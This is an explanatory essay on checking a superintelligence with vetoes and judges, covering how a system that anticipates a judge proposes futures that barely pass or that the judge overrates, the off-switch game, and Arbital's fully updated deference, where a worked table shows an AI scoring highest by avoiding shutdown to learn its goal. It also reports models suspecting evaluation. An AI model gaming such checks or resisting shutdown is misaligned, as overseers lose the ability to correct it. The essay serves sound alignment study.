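These arguments are compatible with having a veto. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg objects only to relying on one. He compares the veto to a seatbelt, which makes a sane driver safer but leaves a driver who believes it gives complete protection worse off than having none. A driver with a seatbelt still needs brakes, and neither replaces a map of where the landmines are. Cederborg likens studying the AI's goal to making that map.

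He does describe one way a working veto could make matters worse: by preventing accidental extinction, it could let a project reach an even worse outcome. Without a veto, a clumsy project might have an 80% chance of killing everyone by accident and a 20% chance of achieving its intended goal. If a veto caught every accident and the programmers kept trying, they would eventually achieve the goal. If that goal left people worse off than dead, the veto would have made that outcome five times as likely. This matters only for goals that are worse than extinction, but the hateful minority in the parliament shows that a well-meant goal can be one of them.

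Cederborg considers the position of Bill, one person among billions with no special connection to the judge. Whatever the judge decides, Bill's fate depends mostly on the AI's goals for him. Cederborg proposes giving every person meaningful influence over which wishes about them the AI adopts. For instance, the AI might count other people's wishes about Bill only if those wishes showed concern for his well-being or if he would approve of counting them. The 49% would then have some protection in the goal itself, before any judge voted. However, the AI would no longer simply be doing what humanity as a group wanted.

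Cederborg's case against relying on an extrapolated judge has had little public discussion. The list of posts on ThomasCederborg shows no comments under the 2023 post. In his note on Arbital, Yudkowsky concedes the separate point about the parliament but does not discuss the veto. In the comments on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a reader doubted that analyzing goals of this kind was important, and thought a pause in AI development too unlikely to be worth considering. Cederborg replied that the reader had accepted most of his reasoning and so should accept that the analysis was important.

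Cederborg argues that there are a vast number of ways to map a person to an extrapolated mind and that none is objectively correct. One possible answer is to use several extrapolated judges that rest on different assumptions, and to launch the AI only if they all approve. Many different extrapolations of Steve might disagree about art and religion and still refuse a future in which an AI tortures him. But designers can vary only the assumptions they know they are making, and the most dangerous ones may be those they haven't noticed.

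More judges would also mean more mistaken refusals. If each judge wrongly refuses 10% of good futures, independently of the others, three judges together will pass about 73% of good futures and ten will pass about 35%. A team that kept getting refusals from ten judges might start looking for a bug and then, with a rival close behind, switch the judges off.

A living judge is not a product of extrapolation, and so could catch a potted plant that had fooled every extrapolated contributor. Extrapolated contributors, if the extrapolation worked, could catch subtle cruelty that a living person would miss. If each could veto the launch, a bad future would have to get past both, as in the case of Steve and the thing.

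## How a system behaves when it expects the check

A living judge and a group of extrapolated contributors would together be a strong check on a system that chose a future without regard to them. But a superintelligence would know about them while choosing, and could probably predict their verdict on every future it considered. Anticipation means this prediction, together with any change in the system's behavior that results from it.

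### A pass mark of 5

A small model shows how much anticipation matters. Let U be the score that a future gets under the system's own goal, and J the score the judge would give it. The judge answers yes if J is at least 5. Suppose the programmers wanted people to be happy, but gave the system the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible in human brains. It can propose three futures:

| Future | What happens to people | U | J |
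|---|---|---|---|
| A | They lie in bed, permanently drugged | 10 | 2 |
| B | They take a milder drug, but still see friends and do some work | 8 | 5 |
| C | They take no drug, and live long, healthy lives | 5 | 9 |

A system that ignores the check proposes A, and the judge rejects it. The rejection prevents a disaster, and the makers learn that the future their system ranked highest was unacceptable, even if they see only a 0 from a sealed room.

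A system that expects the check solves a different problem:

maximize U(x) among futures x with J(x) ≥ 5.

Proposing A would now be pointless, because a refusal would mean no drugged people. The system proposes B, and the judge approves it. The judge would have liked C much better, but the system would get three fewer points of U from C than from B, and it gains nothing from a higher J once a plan has passed. As with Armstrong's marketing worlds, this requires no ill will.

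Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes similar behavior in an AI whose programmers keep correcting it. The AI's goal is human happiness, and it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalize that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it starts to design a new one. Later it considers building a separate machine to give people heroin, paying humans to do it, and running advertisements that persuade people to take it voluntarily. Each plan changes just enough to avoid the latest penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the replacement tends to resemble the original because the forbidden behavior probably scored very well under the AI's goal, or the AI wouldn't have attempted it.

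In Arbital's example, the programmers have to notice and forbid each plan, such as heroin or cocaine, before the AI moves on to the next. An AI that can predict its programmers can discard those plans while planning and present only the version that will pass. Yudkowsky's limit of three tries does little to restrain such a system, because the system uses up a try only when a real judge refuses. If it checks a billion futures against its prediction of the judge, its choice amounts to about 30 bits of selection, compared with 1.6 bits for three tries.

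This can happen only if the judge will accept something close to A. Arbital gives tic-tac-toe as a case where no close alternative exists. If a rule forbids playing in the center, a program can't find another square that is almost the center. The future of humanity offers many more options, and nobody could list all the ones that are close to a bad one.

A commenter named Paul objected that nobody sensible would build a system to maximize something and then rule out the bad results with an improvised penalty, because the approach looks "totally doomed". The reply was that even designs meant to avoid this would probably end up maximizing something over a large range of options. CEV partly answers Paul's objection, since its goal refers to what people want instead of trying to list it. But the veto is meant for cases where that goal is wrong, and in those cases CEV with a veto could be the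 kind of system he considered doomed.

### A test or a minimum standard

If a system ignores the check, it proposes whatever best serves its goal, so the verdict is evidence about that goal and the check tests the design. If the system expects the check, the verdict shows only that its proposal meets a minimum standard.

The difference is large in terms of probability. Take the earlier example in which 20% of designs are good and the judge passes 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. A yes then raises the chance that the design is good to 69%. Now suppose that bad systems anticipate the judge so well that they too pass 90% of the time. The odds become

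(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.9 / 0.9) = 1 to 4,

so the chance that the design is good is still 20%. The judge is no less perceptive than before, but the yes carries no information about the design.

A minimum standard is still worth having. People are better off with B than with A, and if the judge raised the pass mark to 8, the system would propose C. With an accurate judge, even a system with a bad goal could produce a good future. If the pass mark were 10, though, nothing in the table would pass.

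The judge might also become suspicious of a future that only just passes. Suppose the pass mark is 5, and the proposals of a system unaware of the judge have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10. Only about 1% would score between 5 and 5.1. A system that anticipated the judge would be much more likely to score in that range. But the judge is in a sealed room and can't tell the programmers how narrow the pass was. Refusing everything that barely passes would only raise the pass mark, and the system can predict the new mark too.

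So far, J has accurately reflected how good each future is. In another future, A*, the drug leaves people walking around and chatting pleasantly but removes every wish of their own. A* is as bad as A and deserves a 2, but the judge sees it as a 5. Its U is 10. The unaware system has no reason to prefer A* to A, but the aware system prefers A* to B, and the judge approves the launch.

If the judge overrates a future by at most e points, then

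true worth of an approved future ≥ pass mark − e.

For A*, e is 3, so the check guarantees a future worth only 2, which is no better than A. The guarantee can be this poor even when the judge's ratings are very accurate on average, because it depends on the worst rating error the system can find among the futures it prefers.

For example, suppose there are many drugs with the same effect as the one in A, and the judge would mistakenly pass one in 1,000 of them. A system that picks one without considering the judge has a 0.1% chance of approval. If the system first predicts the judge's verdict on 1,000 of them, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 10,000, at least one is practically certain to pass.

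One possible defense is to make the judge hard to predict. Suppose a refusal is worth 0 to the system, and C is certain to pass. Then B is worth proposing only if its chance of passing is above 5/8, or 62.5%, so a system that is unsure of the judge may propose C instead. But A* has a higher U, so its threshold is only 50%. If both have a 55% chance, the system will skip B, which people could live with, and propose A*. Unpredictability is therefore least effective against the futures that the system rates highest. If the judge is made unpredictable by deciding partly at random, it will also sometimes refuse a good future.

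AI models already often suspect they are being tested. In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic says the model's frequent suspicions make its behavior in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

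A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily pass the test, or look better in it than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in use, so the tests still helped to compare them.

### Why a system might keep to B

In the model, the system carries out B once the judge has approved it. But after an irreversible launch the judge can no longer intervene, and A still scores 10 while B scores 8. A system that always does whatever looks best at the moment would switch to A. A judge with an accurate forecast would foresee the switch and refuse to launch the system. The system can therefore get B's 8 points only if it will keep to B even when nobody can force it to.

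Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, explains why a rational agent might do so. Under most theories of choice, an agent takes account of everything it has learned and then picks the best action in its present situation. An agent that follows UDT instead picks the policy, or rule for acting in every possible situation, that would have been best to adopt at the outset. It then follows that policy even in a situation where breaking it would lead to a better result.

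| Policy after launch | What an accurate forecast shows | Verdict | U obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out A | A | No | 0 |
| Carry out B | B | Yes | 8 |

An updateless system compares the two rows before the launch and chooses B. When it later sees that it is running and could choose A, it doesn't reconsider, because a system that would reconsider would never have started.

This helps a minimum standard, since the approved future doesn't have to depend on the system still expecting to be judged. But the forecast must be accurate. If it showed B for a system that would in fact carry out A, the standard would constrain the forecast without constraining what happens to people.

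UDT also shows how a check can change a decision without any communication between the judge and the system. The system keeps to B because the verdict depends on a prediction of what it will do.

### Influence without contact

The AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested changed people's minds by talking to them. Slowing a system down or making the judge wait can limit that kind of influence, but neither prevents the system from choosing a different future because it expects the judge's review.

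This can happen in the contributor veto even though the contributors never meet the humanity they vote on, since both exist only as calculations. Extrapolation is supposed to give people everything the AI knows, including that there will be a vote.

In the earlier example, 90% of humanity would like to own artificial people as slaves. If they ask for exactly that, the contributors will refuse. They might therefore agree on a milder servitude that the contributors can just about tolerate (B), or on one that is equally cruel but looks milder (A*). They would only need to want something slightly different from what they would have wanted without the vote, and wouldn't need to deceive anyone in conversation.

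When a system anticipates the judge's decision, the contributors also have more power than a single yes or no suggests. Suppose the ancient Greeks appoint a living judge who will refuse any future without glorious deaths in combat. Humanity's extrapolated volition would not otherwise include such deaths, but it adds a few to get the rest of the future approved. The judge has then shaped the future without requesting anything. Yudkowsky permits off switches, which can only stop the system, and forbids steering wheels, which direct it, but an off switch that the system anticipates can also direct it.

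The one-bit limit doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to what the judge tells the programmers. The system's choice depends on which futures the judge would accept, so two judges who both say yes may have caused very different futures.

Someone might defend this as ordinary compromise, since people regularly moderate their demands when others can block them. A Greek judge who anticipates nothing may veto a wonderful future. If a system that expects the veto would offer the judge a future worth 8, and a system that doesn't would be refused, people might be better off with the first. The objection is that only the people who control the launch get the extra bargaining power. CEV already lets people with strong preferences influence the result, and the contributors take part in that along with everyone else.

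In 2010, Yudkowsky wanted an amendment to stop the main extrapolation from trying to "sneak just over the veto barrier". He didn't say how it would work, but the later procedure on Arbital contains such a step.

### Deleting the concern

In the procedure on Arbital, the AI extrapolates everyone as though nobody were going to check the result, and deletes any remaining concern about the check. The stated purpose is to prevent the check from having a "UDT influence" on the extrapolation and the actual future.

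Arbital doesn't explain the phrase, but a likely reason is that hiding the check would not be enough. If the AI told the extrapolated people that their choice was final, an updateless person would also consider other situations in which she might hear the same words, including a procedure that ends in a vote. If a more cautious answer did better across all of them, she would give it, even though she had seen no sign of a check. To prevent this, the AI has to remove her interest in the possibility of a check as well as her information about it.

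If the deletion works, the check becomes a test again. The would-be slaveholders ask for A, the contributors refuse it, and the AI moves on to the fallback. If the AI had anticipated the check, the contributors might never have discovered that anything was wrong.

The drawback is that nobody gets B. Suppose the contributors value B at 5, a successful fallback at 9 and a shutdown at 0. Exposing the majority's real wishes is then worthwhile for them only if the fallback has at least a 5/9 (about 56%) chance of success. If the fallback is likely to fail and a reckless rival is close behind, they might regret that the majority was so frank.

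The contributors are not allowed to think strategically either, so the procedure depends on two groups of people ignoring part of their situation when they reason.

### What else the deletion removes

Unlike the rest of extrapolation, which adds to what people know and lets them think further, the deletion takes something away, possibly more than the designers intended.

For the slaveholders, the concern is purely tactical. They want A and settle for B because of the vote. Deleting the concern reveals a wish they already had, so it is reasonable to say the AI is still extrapolating the same people.

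Another person may habitually ask, before she uses any power, whether she could justify herself to the people it affects. The coming vote is one reason she asks. If the AI treats this habit as concern about the check and deletes it, it removes part of her conscience. She may then join the majority in asking for something cruel. When the contributors refuse, the fallback may exclude part of her as selfish, even though the AI caused that selfishness.

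A third person may worry that the check is unjust because nobody elected the contributors. He would object even if the vote had no effect on what he asked for, so his objection isn't a tactic. Yudkowsky's 2004 design was supposed to discover objections to the project and change its rules accordingly. If the AI deletes this man's concern, it will treat him as someone who accepts the veto.

Arbital's instruction covers anyone who "worries about being checked", so it could apply to all these people. A narrower version would leave the people unchanged and ask them what they would choose if their answer were final. The woman would keep her conscience and the man his view of unelected contributors. But an updateless person could still take the real vote into account. The designers would have to choose between tolerating some influence from the check and altering the people whose wishes they are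 trying to find out.

### Keeping one fact out of a mind

The deletion also has to be technically possible. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, considers an AI that doesn't model a particular part of reality. He writes that nobody had investigated how to make this last when the AI could revise its own thinking. The main difficulty is that most facts are connected to many others. He asks how an AI could predict the rest of the world very well without learning what is in someone's basement. The AI might build something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose.

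His other example is a brilliant mathematician who must never know whether 333 is a prime number. The mathematician would have to forget the rule that a number is divisible by 3 if its digits add up to a multiple of 3. A request to calculate 3 × (100 + 10 + 1) would also cause trouble, because the answer is 333.

The belief that a vote is coming would be just as hard to remove on its own. Extrapolated people would still know that the people who built and paid for the AI feared a bad result, and that careful engineers add safeguards. Someone who no longer expected a vote might still conclude that the builders wouldn't allow slavery, and this would influence her answer in the same way as expecting the vote.

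Yudkowsky adds that a practical exclusion might not have to be perfect. In the pass-mark model, let p be the probability that the extrapolated people still assign to there being a check. Asking for A gives them 10 × (1 − p) on average, and asking for B gives them 8 whether or not there is a check, so they will ask for A as long as p is below 20%. But this margin shrinks if they have a better alternative than B. If a future close to A scored 9.9 and would pass the check, they would prefer it to A once p exceeded 1%.

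*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues, more pessimistically, that such exclusions are probably only metastable, meaning they hold for a while but can give way. An AI may find that it can't do its job without the thoughts its designers ruled out, and regretfully undo the exclusion. The post relies on a single example, and its subject is an AI's own thinking. People inside an extrapolation can't rewrite the program running them, but the AI can, and it may conclude that leaving their concerns in place would make its predictions of them more accurate.

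### Who does the deleting

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* recommends that designers never run a search for ways to defeat their own safeguards. The search might find a way they hadn't thought of, and even if it finds nothing, they have set their own intelligence against the AI's. The article compares this to building a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast. A system that looks for the highest U that a judge will let through is running this kind of search.

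The article describes two ways to avoid this with a shutdown button. The AI can want the button to exist and to reflect what people decide, or it can make no plans that involve the button. The second is difficult, according to the article, because the best explanation of the world includes the button, and an AI that looks for good explanations will tend to discover it. The deletion is meant to do something similar with the extrapolated people. Attempts to make an AI indifferent to its own switch have a related aim.

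The deletion may be easier in one respect, because the extrapolated people are part of a calculation that the AI controls. The AI can know everything about the vote and still work out what they would choose if they didn't know about it, much as a novelist can write characters who don't know how the book ends. But the AI must still identify the right thoughts, remove them without damaging anything else, and report the result faithfully.

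An AI that could do all this would have to be very good at extrapolating people and honest about what it found. The veto would still be useful, because if humanity's real wishes were terrible, such an AI would carry them out unless someone stopped it. In that case the deletion helps, because it prevents the majority from disguising what it wants.

If the AI has the wrong goal, the deletion offers no protection. An AI that reads people's wishes from a potted plant will delete the plant's concerns. A more capable AI that has its own goal and chooses its proposals with the judge in mind will keep doing so even after the extrapolated people have stopped worrying. It would also decide which of their thoughts counted as worries.

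The designers could ask for two extrapolations, one with the deletion and one without, and have a separate program report only whether the results match. A difference would show that the check or the deletion had affected people's choices, but not which. A match would be reassuring only if the AI had run both extrapolations honestly.

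## Override through the AI's uncertainty about its goal

An override works only if the AI lets people use it. An AI that is certain of its goal has a reason to prevent this, because a future under a different goal scores badly by its current goal. Some researchers have hoped to remove that reason by leaving the AI unsure of its true goal. If people know something about the goal that the AI doesn't, their attempt to use the override is a sign that the AI is making a mistake, and it should want to stop.

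### Programmers as evidence

The idea appears in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), three years before the essay on extrapolated volition. In this design, the AI treats the goal its programmers gave it as a hypothesis about something outside itself, called "Friendliness", rather than as correct by definition. Whatever the programmers type is evidence about Friendliness. In the full design, even the AI's own code is only evidence, since a line of code shows that some programmer once thought it was a good idea.

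Yudkowsky works through an example with 100,000 imaginary cases. The AI assigns a 90% probability to an action X being Friendly, and estimates that its programmers seldom misjudge whether an action is Friendly.

| | They call X Friendly | They call X unFriendly | They say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

If the programmers approve of X, the chance that X is Friendly rises to 72,000 / 72,100, or 99.86%. If they object, the chance that X is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.9%, so one typed sentence outweighs the AI's own strong opinion. Silence counts slightly in favor of X, because programmers are more likely to comment on a bad action than on a good one.

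The same reasoning gives the AI a motive to stay correctable. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right. The plan then has an 81% chance of achieving actual Friendliness. The doubt about the description usually doesn't affect which plan the AI chooses, because it applies equally to every plan. It matters when one plan would cut the AI off from its programmers, because the AI would then never find out if the description was wrong.

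This AI has no rule requiring it to obey. Yudkowsky thought such a rule would be dangerous because an AI whose highest goal was to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they were always satisfied.

He also saw that the AI's trust in its programmers would be limited, because their claim to be reliable is just another statement they make. If the AI reads about human nature and decides there is a 0.2% chance that they are badly deluded about their own reliability, nothing they type can make it more than 99.8% sure of anything. If it catches them lying about something basic, it may discard almost everything they have taught it.

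He also did not intend the programmers' authority to last. His ideal AI would do the right thing even if every programmer was wrong about what that was. He mentions that a superintelligence could in theory scan a programmer's brain to find out why the programmer held some belief, and an AI that can do this has little need to ask the programmers anything. Their word is therefore decisive early on, when the AI knows little, but carries less weight as the AI becomes more dangerous.

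### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalized a similar hope as a theorem in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action worth some amount U to a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but only the human knows U. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

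Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers behind the game, later illustrated it with a hotel booking, which Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells. Rob is an AI assistant that might book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth

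0.6 × 30 = 18.

The extra 8 points come from the bad bookings that Alice prevents, which have a 40% chance of arising and would be worth −20 points to her on average.

In general, let G be the expected gain from the cases where the action is good, and L the expected loss from the cases where it is bad, each multiplied by its probability. For the hotel, G is 18 and L is 8. Acting at once is worth G − L, doing nothing is worth 0, and asking a reliable human is worth G. Asking is therefore never worse than acting or doing nothing, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is very confident. If Rob expects a value between −10 and 90, and so is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

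The robot defers because it can learn about U from the human's decision. It would learn nothing about U from lightning hitting the switch, so it would have good reason to install a lightning rod. Uncertainty about the goal is not enough by itself to make an agent defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can't learn more about its goal may as well replace the possible values with their average and act as if it were certain.

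*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the theorem applies only to an AI that is already trying to maximize what a human wants, and that building one is a difficult open problem. This is a problem for anyone planning to launch a sovereign AI, because an override is supposed to help when the programmers have tried to give the AI that goal and failed.

### When Alice makes mistakes

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Rob then loses a tenth of the good bookings and makes a tenth of the bad ones, so asking is worth

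0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 8 = 15.4.

That is still better than 10. If an action looks good on average, asking beats acting as long as

the human's error rate < L / (G + L).

For the hotel, the limit is 8/26, or about 31%. When Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, L is only 0.5 and G is 40.5, so the limit falls to about 1.2%. Rob will then book without asking if Alice errs 2% of the time.

Rob would have a case for ignoring Alice even if she had said no. There would still be a 16% chance that she wanted the hotel, and if she did, she would probably like it much more than she would otherwise dislike it. Booking would therefore still be worth about 2.8 on average. Neth uses this to distinguish deferring from listening. Rob would always be willing to hear Alice's opinion if it could then act as it chose, but a working off switch removes that freedom.

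Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't claim that a robot should always defer. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car has little doubt about where to go, and the toddler is likely to press the switch for no good reason. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that

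incentive to defer = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S is how sharply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with the action's value, averaged over the robot's beliefs. C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is unsure and the human is discerning. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it just as often but at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

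Designers could try to keep the robot's incentive to allow shutdown high by making it less sure of its goal than the evidence warrants. But this also makes the robot less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. A superintelligence deciding the future of humanity would have an enormous number of possible actions. It might also regard the people at its switch as unreliable, much as a toddler would be, at least on questions of fact.

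### Three assumptions

Neth argues that the guarantee of deference depends on three assumptions, none of which is safe to make about a real AI. One is that the AI, Rob, can read the actual preferences of the human, Alice, from her decision. Alice might mumble, lie, deceive herself or say no for strategic reasons. Designers can't make Rob ignore these possibilities, because an AI that believed people never send misleading signals would deal with people very badly. However small the chance of a misleading signal, Rob will stop asking once it is confident enough.

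The other two assumptions concern the value of learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a well-known theorem about free information, which I. J. Good proved in 1967, two years after he described the intelligence explosion. Suppose an agent can hear one of several messages m before it chooses an action a. Then

Σ P(m) × max E[U(a) | m] ≥ max E[U(a)],

where each maximum is over the available actions. On average, hearing the message first can't lead to a worse choice.

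Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. Some theories of rational choice allow an agent to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such an agent may refuse free information in case it is misleading. Many people are cautious in this way, and designers might want a powerful AI to be cautious too. The theorem would then no longer guarantee that the AI would choose to learn what people prefer.

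The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will revise its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Computing those revisions exactly is in general too hard for any computer to do quickly, so a real AI would have to approximate them. It would also know that it is a physical machine that can malfunction. Neth has shown elsewhere that if an agent thinks there is any chance it will revise its beliefs incorrectly, then in some situations it should turn down free information.

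The objection about misleading signals is the most damaging of these, because it requires only ordinary human fallibility. Neth doesn't estimate how often an AI would refuse to defer, and it might nearly always defer. But he sees no reason to expect refusals to be very rare, and a single one could do permanent harm. He borrows an example from Russell in which an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The AI goes ahead without asking if it is confident enough that people would approve and unsure enough of understanding their answer correctly.

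Neth sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that an AI will be safe. Strong assumptions allow impressive theorems, but machines that meet those assumptions may never exist. Very little can be proved from assumptions weak enough to cover real machines. He leaves open whether there are useful assumptions in between.

### An AI that already knows the answer

Now suppose Rob has studied Alice for years and knows exactly what each booking would be worth to her. Rob can make the good bookings and skip the bad ones without asking.

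| What Rob does | Average value to Alice |
|---|---|
| Books at once | 10 |
| Asks, and Alice is always right | 18 |
| Asks, and Alice is wrong 10% of the time | 15.4 |
| Learns the value and decides alone | 18 |

Once Rob knows that a hotel is good, it gains nothing by asking Alice, even if she never makes mistakes. If she sometimes makes them, asking loses her 2.6 points on average. L is now zero, and so is the error rate Rob will tolerate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any robot certain of the human's preferences will defer only to a perfectly rational human. They also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

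A superintelligence would have plenty of other sources of information about its goal, and might even predict what the person at the switch would do. In an exchange with Yudkowsky printed in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Russell explains that the AI in an assistance game announces its action and waits unless it is already certain what the human will decide. If it is certain, it gains nothing by waiting. So a system that can predict a check perfectly may have no incentive to keep the check working, even if its goal is the right one.

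An AI may also bypass the human because it knows something that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI has code that would delete files from a person's computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

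| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one. The AI and the person want exactly the same thing here, and the person makes no mistakes.

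Garber and colleagues prove that an AI never needs to defer if it observes everything the human observes. They also show that telling the human more, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often. Keeping the people at the switch well informed therefore won't necessarily strengthen an override.

### Three utility functions and six policies

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* applies the point about learning to an AI that has a reason to accept shutdown. The AI thinks its true goal is one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, each with a probability of one third. No outcome is close to the best for all three. The AI also believes that people know which function is right, in the sense that they would act differently depending on which it was.

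The AI comes to favor U₁ and starts to pursue it. Then it sees the programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ must be wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ at 50% each. At first, Arbital allows it five policies. It can keep pursuing U₁, switch to U₂, switch to U₃, pursue an equal mixture of U₂ and U₃, or shut down and leave everything to people. It prefers shutting down to the mixture if

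½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m) < ½U₂(h₂) + ½U₃(h₃).

Here m is the best outcome the AI can achieve for the mixture, h₂ is what people would bring about if U₂ were right, and h₃ is what they would bring about if U₃ were right.

Suppose the AI would score 100 on whichever function it pursued and 0 on the others, or 50 on both U₂ and U₃ if it divided its efforts. People are less capable and would score only 60, but they would pursue the right function. The mixture is worth 50 and shutdown is worth 60, so the AI shuts down.

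With more candidates, people could be much less capable. If there were 1,000 equally likely functions and the AI had to divide its efforts among them, it would score 0.1 on each, and people would only have to score higher. The argument fails if the AI can satisfy the remaining candidates fairly well at once. If U₂ counts paperclips and U₃ counts staples, a universe filled half with paperclips and half with staples will probably score higher than anything people would do.

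So far, this looks like a strong reason to accept an override. But the AI has a sixth policy: it can avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that function. If it has a 95% chance of getting the right answer, the options are:

| Policy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Keep pursuing U₁ | 0 |
| Switch to U₂, or switch to U₃ | 50 |
| Pursue the mixture | 50 |
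| Shut down and leave it to people | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn, then act | 95 |

An AI that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to accept shutdown because people act on knowledge of the goal that it lacks. But their actions also reveal that knowledge, so the AI can learn it by watching them. Once it has, it no longer gains anything by deferring to them, because they know nothing more about the goal and are worse at carrying it out.

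### Resistance before certainty

People can't rely on the switch even while the AI is still learning, because the AI compares the policies before it has learned anything. It doesn't know yet whether the answer will be U₂ or U₃, but it knows that it will probably have an answer later and that a shutdown now would prevent it from using that answer. The 95 in the last row is already better than 60, so the AI has a reason to resist today.

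Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be about as hard to correct as one with a fixed goal, namely the goal it would have after seeing all the evidence. It would also resist the programmers' attempts to change how it learned, because a different way of learning would lead it to a different final goal.

With the numbers above, the sixth policy is better than shutdown only if it has more than a 60% chance of success. A weak AI might not be able to count on escaping the programmers or working out what they want, so it might accept shutdown. A superintelligence that had already been launched would probably rate its chances higher. The AI's uncertainty may therefore be useful during laboratory testing but stop being useful when the AI takes control.

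Arbital considers several ways to keep the AI from ceasing to defer as it learns. The designers might make it believe that it could never learn from observation whether U₂ or U₃ was right. But it accepts shutdown only if it expects people to behave differently in the two cases, and it could observe that behavior. If people would instead do the same thing in both cases, and this was fairly good under both functions, the AI could probably find something even better under both and do that itself. If its uncertainty had nothing to do with human behavior, it would have no reason to defer to people, and would eventually average over the possibilities it couldn't rule out.

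The programmers think that the AI will draw the wrong conclusion about its goal even after it has taken their objections into account. To agree with them, the AI would have to believe this too, and believe that people would do better without it. But an AI that learns of a mistake normally corrects it and then trusts its corrected conclusion. Arbital compares the problem to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die whether he stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo, because whichever city he chooses will be the wrong one. Some theories of choice can represent such a situation, but nobody has turned one into a design for an AI that shuts down.

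### Whether the final goal would be wrong

The sixth policy isn't obviously bad for people. If the true human utility function is U₂, then an AI that finds this out and scores 95 serves them better than they would serve themselves. The policy is dangerous if all the candidate utility functions are wrong. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color but isn't sure what that color is. When people try to shut it down, it asks them for their favorite color, and once they answer red, it kills them and makes red paperclips.

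Russell objected that this AI is certain of something absurd. Its designers must have given zero probability to every goal except paperclips in one of three colors. Nobody who took the uncertainty approach seriously would do that, since the approach starts with a wide range of possible goals and lets the evidence narrow them down. Defenders of the approach add that if the true function is among the candidates, people have no reason to want a shutdown when the AI is right that it would be bad for them. If the AI is wrong about that, it has a mistaken belief about the world, which could happen with any design.

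Russell also considered an AI whose range of possible goals leaves out the exact right one but includes one that is 0.1% different, meaning that people would still get at least 99.9% of the value. They would probably do far worse on their own. That is hard to deny, but it is true because he defined the difference by how much value is lost, and it doesn't show that designers could get that close. A goal can resemble the right one and still miss something essential, such as whether anyone is conscious.

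Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops learning about its goal when further evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering it, even if the AI is still uncertain. It then maximizes the average of the remaining possibilities. He expected that average to be far from human values under any learning rule that people know how to write down. With the right rule, the AI would be a sovereign that nobody needed to stop, but if its programmers left out one line of the code, it wouldn't let them add it later.

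The two men also disagreed about whether an AI would ask before adopting the sixth policy. Russell treated "do nothing, keep observing" as an action like any other, so he expected the AI to announce it and wait unless it was sure that people would allow it. That must be right in the off-switch game, because a rational human's refusal proves that the action is bad by the AI's own standard. It doesn't follow for the paperclip AI, because people's refusal to let it continue shows that they dislike paperclips but doesn't show their favorite color, which is all the AI needs to learn from them.

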